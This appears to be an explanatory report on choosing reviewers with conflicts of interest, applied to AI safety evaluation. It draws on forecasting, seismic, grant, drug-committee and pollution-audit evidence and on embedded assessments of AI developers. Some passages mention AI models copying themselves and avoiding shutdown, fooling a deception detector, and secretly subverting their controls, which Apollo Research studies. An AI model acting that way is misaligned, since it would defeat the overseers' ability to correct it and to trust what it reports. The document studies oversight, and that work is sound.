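The organisers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had more to read, including a series by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and they could attend three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The project was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would.

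They mostly didn't. The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because of the political response to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments had begun to pay attention, so the discussions caused at most some of the movement.

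### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The groups also agreed on some important forecasts. The median participant in each gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

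Disagreements about the next few years explained little of the gap. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

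Some popular indicators did not help. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030. The concerned group put the probability of world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 at 43%, while the sceptics put it at 2%. Participants within each group also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten participants thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that it would show people could control powerful AI, and others that more dangerous AI would follow.

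The two groups' estimates were much closer over longer periods. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as AI halving the human population, the median estimate was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. But the concerned participants expected the danger mostly before 2100, while the sceptics thought it was spread over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

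This reflected a disagreement about evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants thought AI would be too unusual for past rates of change to guide forecasts, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing from leading alignment researchers (people who work on making AI do what its users intend) becoming much less worried.

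That result is discouraging for a board that hopes argument will settle a disagreement, because reviewers who trust only their own side's judgement can understand an opponent perfectly and still not be persuaded. Rosenberg and colleagues mention training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes, but the project can't separate these. A safety researcher whose career was built on the danger of AI and a superforecaster with a reputation for caution both had something to lose by changing their minds, but both might also have been sincere.

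The answers to crux questions are also unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two deadly disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% after about ten minutes on the question. After about an hour on a similar question, their median was 17%, lower than their original estimate. A board that uses cruxes should give its experts enough time to think about them.

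### What the outcomes have shown so far

Most of the cruxes won't resolve until 2030, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four AI benchmarks, including the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%.

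The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. A board that checked only the experts' AI forecasts would have concluded that they weren't optimistic enough, when their climate forecasts were too optimistic.

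People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the results give a regulator no good reason to trust either the worried or the unworried group's figure for 2100 over the other's. The comparison may become more useful in 2030, when the next large set of questions resolves.

### Proponents and evaluators in earthquake studies

If opposed experts can't agree, a board can let them make their cases and have someone else make the estimate. Nuclear regulators do this for earthquake hazards. A plant has to withstand shaking so rare that nobody may ever have recorded it at the site, and seismologists disagree about how to estimate it. In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance from its Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) on how to use expert judgement in seismic hazard studies. Ake, Munson and colleagues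 (2018) brought it up to date in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

The procedure gives people distinct roles. A *resource expert* explains a data set, model or method impartially, including its weaknesses. A *proponent* argues for a particular interpretation and answers questions about it. An *evaluator* judges how well the evidence supports each competing interpretation. An *integrator* combines those judgements into a probability distribution, and the same team often serves as both evaluator and integrator. A *review panel* checks both the technical work and the procedure while the study is under way.

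The evaluators' distribution is supposed to cover the full range of technically defensible views and give each the weight it deserves. They don't vote for the best interpretation, so a proponent who thinks the others are wrong can strongly influence the study without deciding its result.

In a small field, nearly everyone favours some model, so the procedure allows a proponent to become an evaluator. He must stop defending his own model and judge it by the same standards as the others. He must also understand the opposing models well enough to explain why an informed person might hold them, and give them weight if they are defensible. He writes down the reasons for his weights so that the review panel can challenge them, and he shares responsibility for the final distribution.

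Suppose the rival evaluates the deception test. The estimated chance of passing is 0.7 based on the detector's laboratory results, 0.2 based on his own analysis of its weaknesses, and 0.4 based on the record of similar projects. With fair weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.43. If he favours his own analysis and uses weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, it falls to about 0.38. He has still biased the result, but by much less than if the board had accepted his 0.2. The review panel can also ask why his analysis deserves half the weight.

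Regulators have used SSHAC studies for decades, which is good evidence that specialists will accept these roles but weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the earthquakes that matter most are too rare to check them against. Participants in the forensic experiment thought they were objective and were biased anyway, so the rival could sincerely but wrongly believe that he had stopped being a proponent. The written reasons and the review panel are therefore more reassuring than his promise to be fair.

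### Roles for the five candidates

The board can use all five of its candidates if it doesn't ask them all for the same thing.

| Candidate | Role | What the board asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Former co-author | Proponent | The best case for the method, and the results that would change his mind |
| Developer's employee | Resource expert | How real models behave and how past trials went, but no probability |
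| Rival researcher | Opposing proponent | The method's weaknesses, and help in designing a fair trial |
| Generalist forecaster | Evaluator and integrator | How often similar projects succeed, and the final estimate |
| Academic | Member of the review panel | Whether the evaluators answered every serious objection |

An employee reporting on a proposal's trials could mislead the review board by describing only the ones that went well, so the board should ask her for a complete list of trials before asking about any results. Recusing a rival expert would remove the rival's bias, but the board would lose the person most likely to find a fatal flaw.

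The forecaster's role is the hardest to fill well. She has little to gain from either verdict, but if the co-author and the rival disagree about whether a model can learn to fool the detector, she may not be able to tell who is right. She needs a second evaluator who can follow the technical argument and has no competing method, perhaps a specialist in fraud or malware detection. The review panel needs at least one such specialist too, because the academic can notice an unanswered objection but may not recognise a bad answer. None of the five candidates fits that description, so the board will have to look further.

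## Excluding, disclosing or balancing conflicts of interest

There may be no specialist who understands deception tests and has no method of her own to defend. The board then has to choose between people who know the subject but have a stake in it and people who have no stake but know less. It can exclude the first group through recusal, let them review but require them to declare their stakes, or use several of them and try to make their biases cancel out.

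### When a biased insider beats a neutral outsider

Suppose the board could see a reviewer's errors on many similar proposals. The *bias* is the average error, and the *spread* is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. If *n* reviewers have the same bias and their other errors are independent, the average of their estimates has

mean squared error = bias² + spread²/*n*

An insider who is typically 0.15 too hopeful, with a spread of 0.10, has a mean squared error of 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325. An outsider with no bias and a spread of 0.25 has a mean squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625. A board that can use only one reviewer should take the insider, despite the bias.

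| Panel | From bias | From spread | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0.0325 |
| One outsider | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Five insiders with the same bias | 0.0225 | 0.0020 | 0.0245 |
| Five outsiders | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Five outsiders and one insider | 0.0006 | 0.0090 | 0.0096 |
| Two insiders with opposite biases | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

With five reviewers of each kind, the outsiders' average judgment is more accurate than the insiders', because averaging doesn't remove the insiders' shared bias. This is already true with three of each.

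That assumes the outsiders make independent mistakes. People who know little about a field may all have read the same survey article. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of five outsiders rises to 0.0375, and one biased insider would be more accurate than the five together.

Excluding every insider is a mistake in this example, even when the outsiders are independent. Adding one insider to the five outsiders and taking a plain average lowers the error from 0.0125 to 0.0096, because only a sixth of the insider's bias enters the average.

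The board could also subtract a bias of known size. Taking 0.15 off the insider's estimate would leave only the error from spread, 0.01, so one corrected insider would be more accurate than five outsiders. A rough correction also helps, as long as it is less than twice the real bias. But if the real bias is 0.05 and the board subtracts 0.15, the error rises from 0.0125 to 0.02. Subtraction works only on sincere bias, because a strategic reviewer can exaggerate more to offset it.

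To balance reviewers, the board needs to know only that their biases point in opposite directions and are roughly similar in size, not how large they are. If the co-author is 0.15 too high and the rival 0.15 too low, their average has an error of 0.005. If the rival is only 0.05 too low, the error is 0.0075, still lower than with five outsiders. The danger is getting the direction of a bias wrong. The board doesn't know which way the employee's shares bias her, and if it pairs her with the co-author and both are 0.15 too high, the error is 0.0275.

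### Reviewers who know the applicant's field

The numbers above are invented, but the economist Danielle Li measured the same trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. Her paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) linked 93,558 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The NIH already bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so Li was studying shared research interests, which the rules allow.

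Good scientists get cited more, so a reviewer who favours people he cites may only be recognising merit. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but similar publication records.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants often submit research that is nearly finished and publish it whether or not they get the money. She therefore counted citations to applicants' papers that were on the same topic as the application and came out too soon after the review for the grant to have affected them.

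Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of a grant by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributes about 0.5 points of this to bias, which helped an applicant as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees responded over 50% more strongly to differences in quality when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area, so a weak application could do worse in front of a reviewer who knew the subject.

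Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2.7% of the decisions would have changed, and NIH-funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also worries that reviewers who favour their own subfields discourage newcomers, an effect her estimate leaves out.

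This is good evidence against excluding everyone who works near a proposal, but not for filling a panel with such people. About 30 reviewers attended the average NIH committee meeting, and only two of them had cited the average applicant, so the committees were much closer to the panel of five outsiders and one insider than to the panel of five insiders. Citations are also a weaker measure of quality in AI safety, where a method can be popular with researchers and still fail on a real system.

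The committees varied widely. In the worst quarter to third of them, better applications were *less* likely to get funded, though Li notes that these committees may have been pursuing other goals, such as helping new investigators. Removing the influence of related reviewers made little difference compared with this variation, so a funder with perfect conflict rules could still have a much bigger problem with some of its panels.

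*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers judged proposals more harshly when their own expertise was closer to the topic. They may have seen flaws that others missed, or they may have disliked competition. Under rules like the NIH's, the board would probably have to bar a proposer's co-author but could keep a rival whose connection to the proposal is purely intellectual. This would remove the bias in the proposal's favor but leave the bias against it.

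### Company ties on drug committees

Rules about financial interests are easier to write than rules about intellectual sympathy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on drugs and requires members to report their financial interests. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but the FDA recused only about 1% of members.

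Votes at a 2005 FDA committee meeting on three painkillers made it look dangerous to let experts with conflicts of interest vote. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the FDA had excluded the members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market.

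That meeting was not typical. Lurie and colleagues looked at 43 meetings where someone who voted had a conflict. Excluding those people would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it would not have changed the result at any of them. Exclusion can also deprive a committee of knowledge it needs. A meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

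Surprisingly, people with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without conflicts. People with ties to the drug's own maker were, if anything, less likely to vote for it, but only 11 meetings were suitable for that comparison, so the estimate is very uncertain. Perhaps doctors who consult for any drug company tend to be enthusiastic about new drugs. A chairman who added a competitor's consultant to balance the maker's would have added someone who leaned towards approval.

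*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, did find an effect of ties to the maker. It examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Compared with members who had no ties, members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and members who sat on advisory boards only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting in favour, these ratios correspond to chances of about 69% and 88%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ detectably from members with no ties.

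The ties were not assigned at random, and a company may well invite scientists who already admire its drug onto its advisory board. The board seat would then reflect their opinion rather than cause it. This hardly matters to someone choosing reviewers, because a scientist with such a seat is likely to vote for the drug either way.

For AI, these results suggest that a reviewer who advises only the developer under review is more worrying than one who has worked for several developers, provided those developers want different verdicts. But every AI company might welcome a precedent for lenient approval, in which case a reviewer with ties to all of them would still lean towards approval, like the consultants in the first study who worked for competitors.

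Rules about direct payments can also miss payments made through an organisation. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who seldom receive company money directly. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11% of the meetings, the group's donors included the company whose drug the committee was judging.

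Often nobody at the meeting heard about these ties. Members might report them under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the FDA's form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes. Still, a board that asks AI safety researchers only about shares and consulting fees would make the same omission. It should also ask who funds their employers.

### Does declaring a stake make advice better?

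Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and keeps every expert's knowledge available. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can make advice worse.

Cain describes the experiment in his dissertation. Students guessed the value of the coins in six jars, each holding between $10 and $30. Some of them, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, they received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew the range.

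In one group, the advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimators guessed too high. The researchers kept this incentive secret in one of these two groups and explained it in the other, in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. They also paid all the advisers for accurate private estimates, to compare what the advisers believed with what they said.

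| Average per jar | Advisers paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which was not enough to offset the $4 rise in the advice.

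The errors are a little hard to interpret because the students tended to underestimate the money in the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so an inflated suggestion could bring an estimator closer to the truth by accident. Cain also compared the guesses with the private estimates of the advisers paid for accuracy. By that standard, the average error was $3.41 without a conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

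*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on two likely reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. One is *strategic exaggeration*, in which the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. The other is *moral licensing*, in which the adviser feels less obliged to hold back because the listener has been warned. Either could affect the co-author. If he has told the board that the proposer is his friend, he may feel freer to praise the method.

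The listener's half of the problem may be harder to fix. In another experiment that Cain reports, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Their answers followed the suggestions. Warning some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference. A board can reduce the influence of such advice by having its members write down their estimates before they read a review by someone with a conflict of interest.

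Professional reviewers may not do much better. Lab Manager's *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* reports an experiment in which authors' declared conflicts didn't change most reviewers' assessments.

Other researchers have defended disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three of the replies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned the true values and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah argued that disclosure works in professions such as medicine, where it reminds people of a strong norm of putting the client first.

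Cain and Banker answer that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew that the true value lay in a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it, so the feedback exposed them as liars. In Church and Kuang's experiment, if a listener asked for a penalty, the system punished any adviser who had given bad advice. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's painkiller can usually believe, or at least plausibly claim to believe, that the patient needs it.

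Cain helped to write the original study, so his reputation is at stake. But his distinction is useful, and it makes the two sets of results compatible. If the employee says that the detector caught 92 of 100 models in a trial the board can inspect, the board knows from her declared shares what to check, and she knows that a false figure will be discovered. If she says that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, no later event is likely to prove that she lied. Disclosure should help much more with the first statement than with the second.

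Reputation alone may not be enough. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They too warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and add that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

Disclosure can even make people follow advice they distrust. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide away from the adviser. The board should therefore ask the co-author to leave the room before it discusses his review.

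The board still needs reviewers to disclose their conflicts, because it can't recuse anyone, adjust for a bias or balance its panel without knowing who has a stake. But it's a mistake to collect the declarations and then do nothing with them. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) similarly argues for moving from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

### Reviewers who are also applicants

In a small field, many of the people best able to judge a grant application have submitted one themselves. A fund that receives 800 applications and wants three opinions on each needs 2,400 reviews. If every applicant writes three, the fund gets all the reviews it needs, but each reviewer is judging competitors.

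Suppose four teams, A, B, C and D, compete for two grants, and each scores the other three from 0 to 10. Everyone privately agrees that A deserves 8, B 7, C 6 and D 4. If they all score honestly, A and B get the grants. But if C gives B a 3, B's average falls to (7 + 7 + 3)/3 = 5.67, and C wins the second grant with its average of 6. C can do this without praising itself or persuading anyone, and its low score for B is hard to distinguish from high standards.

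The fund can stop this by *splitting the pool*. It divides the teams at random into two groups, has each group score only the other, and gives one grant to the best team in each. If A and D are in one group and B and C in the other, C scores A and D. C's scores can't affect whether C beats B, so C has nothing to gain from a false score.

The fund has to fix the number of grants for each group beforehand. If it pooled the scores and gave the grants to the two highest-scoring teams overall, C could lower its score for A from 8 to 3. A's average from B and C would then be 5.5, and C would get the grant instead of A.

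Fixing the number of grants per group can exclude some of the best proposals. If A and B land in the same group, as they do in one of the three possible splits, only one of them can win, and the other grant goes to C. The loss is smaller, relative to the number of grants, in a large competition. With 100 applicants and 20 grants, each group will usually contain between eight and 12 of the best 20, so typically one or two of the best proposals would lose out to ones ranked just below the top 20.

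Splitting also halves the number of applicants who can judge any one proposal. If only six teams understand a topic, each can get reviews from about three of the others. A reviewer in a split pool has no reason to lie about competitors, but also no reason to work hard on the reviews. The fund could require reviewers to explain their judgments in writing and refuse to consider applications from those who don't.

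The split doesn't prevent two friends in different groups from praising each other's proposals. *Random assignment* makes that harder to arrange. If the fund draws three reviewers for each proposal from 50 people, each friend has a 6% chance of getting the other's proposal, and the chance that both do is less than 1%. If reviewers chose what to read, the friends could pick each other's proposals.

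But a purely random draw ignores expertise, and the calculation with insiders and outsiders showed how serious that can be. A compromise is to list everyone competent to judge a proposal, remove those with a close personal or financial tie, and draw from the rest. If three reviewers are drawn from ten people, the chance of drawing a particular one rises to 30%. In a narrow area of AI safety, the list may have only four names, so drawing three at random offers very little protection.

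A fund that can't split its pool can look for strategic scoring afterwards by comparing each reviewer's scores with other reviewers' scores for the same proposals. Suppose individual scores typically differ from the others' average by two points, and a reviewer who is also an applicant has scored four direct rivals an average of 1.5 points lower than others did. Chance often shifts an average of four differences by a full point, so this gap could easily be chance. The same average gap across 16 rivals would be strong evidence that she is harder on them than others are, but at three reviews a year she would need more than five years to review that many.

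The fund can detect a general pattern much sooner. If 200 applicants each score one direct rival, chance typically moves their average by only about 0.14 points, so an average markdown of half a point would stand out. That would be a good reason to change the rules, but not to accuse anyone, because the fund wouldn't know which applicants had caused the problem.

A reviewer who consistently gives low scores to proposals competing with her own may be sincere, since people who have chosen one method often think badly of the alternatives. If she scores similar proposals higher in rounds she hasn't entered, she is more likely to be scoring strategically.

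### Two public funders' rules

AISI requires its final panel to be independent of the sponsors who help applicants, while ARIA seeks opinions from reviewers without conflicts. AISI's rule covers only ties to sponsors. A panellist could still have a rival method or an old friendship with an applicant, so the panel also needs rules about those.

ARIA's approach works best when it can find several well-informed people who make different mistakes. If everyone competent in a subject has worked or competed with the applicant, insisting on reviewers without conflicts may leave a single outsider whose score could be far off in either direction. ARIA's programme director could then ask a conflicted specialist for specific objections, without a score, and have the outsider check each one. The specialist's bias could still affect which objections they list, but a false objection is much easier to catch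 than a score that is two points too low.

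## Who appoints and pays the reviewer

AISI and ARIA choose the people who review research proposals, and an applicant can't replace a reviewer who gives a low score. A developer that wants outsiders to vouch for its system has much more control, because it usually picks the assessor, decides what the assessor may see and negotiates over what the assessor may publish. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had similar control over their pollution auditors, until economists and the state regulator changed the arrangement for about half of the factories.

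### Random auditors for 473 factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though an auditor could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, needed a new certificate every two years, and could lose it for filing a false report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors must have skipped some readings.

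Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. About half kept the old system. The researchers assigned each of the others a random auditor, whom the factory had to accept, and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

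In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system and about 6% under the new one. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have attracted attention. The drop wasn't only due to better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the results held when the researchers compared each firm with itself.

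The factories with the new audits also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and that it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment. A truthful report of severe pollution could therefore lead to a harsh penalty for the factory.

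### Why no single change can take the credit

Every factory in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If the auditor gets a good fee but nobody repeats the readings, the factory can still offer a bribe. If someone repeats the readings but the factory still chooses its auditor, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. Even an auditor drawn at random can't do a proper job for 24,000 rupees. The argument is plausible, but testing it would have required groups of factories that got only some of the changes.

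Higher pay alone probably didn't make the auditors report honestly. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old one, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the readings properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who cared only about the fee would have kept the increase and gone on inventing figures. Linking pay to accuracy seems to have improved reporting further in the second year, but all the auditors in the reformed group became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so that evidence doesn't come from a randomised comparison.

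A regulator that copied only one part might get less than a quarter of the benefit. For instance, if AI developers paid into a central pool but still chose their own assessors, the assessors would have almost as much reason to be lenient as before. The experiment also covered only one kind of audit in one Indian state. Nobody can check a judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely by taking a second measurement ten days later, as someone else can with a factory's waste water.

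### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and four more by November 2026. Two of the five covered sabotage, two covered AI that automates research, and one covered misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic asked for the first review and supplied much of the evidence for it through internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The reviewers conceded that their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

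A company can also keep evidence from the public by leaving it out of a report, and a reviewer's right to contest redactions does not cover such omissions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contained no redactions on which Anthropic wanted METR's comments. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the omitted material through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

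METR was nevertheless quite critical in that review. It found fault with the survey's sample and questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, so the review is hard to see as a favour to a client.

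The companies also had a say over publication in another METR project. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically rather than tie it to particular releases. That should help, because an assessor who reports a week before a launch is under pressure from everyone who has worked towards the date.

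### Anthropic's three levels of access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it conceals.

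METR is the only assessor in the highest of three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information, can publish without approval, and have the same right as METR to dispute redactions.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. This may be innocent, since a company has good reason to check that an assessor can keep secrets before telling it more. But SecureBio is now judging a company that will soon decide whether to give it more access, which puts it in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat who hoped for next year's contract.

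According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Both arrangements give reviewers desks and access to documents, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

### OpenAI's four agreements

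OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors with very different jobs: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who train them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely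 for being unfavourable.

Apollo's staff may learn a lot from conversations that they can't publish. Suppose an engineer tells one of them that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but without independent evidence it can't tell readers that the system was off.

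Transluce, another nonprofit research group, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

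Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because these often include the newest and most capable models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee.

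METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but the possibility of another offer still gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

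| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods, for four months | Redactions, and limits on using conversations with staff |
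| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

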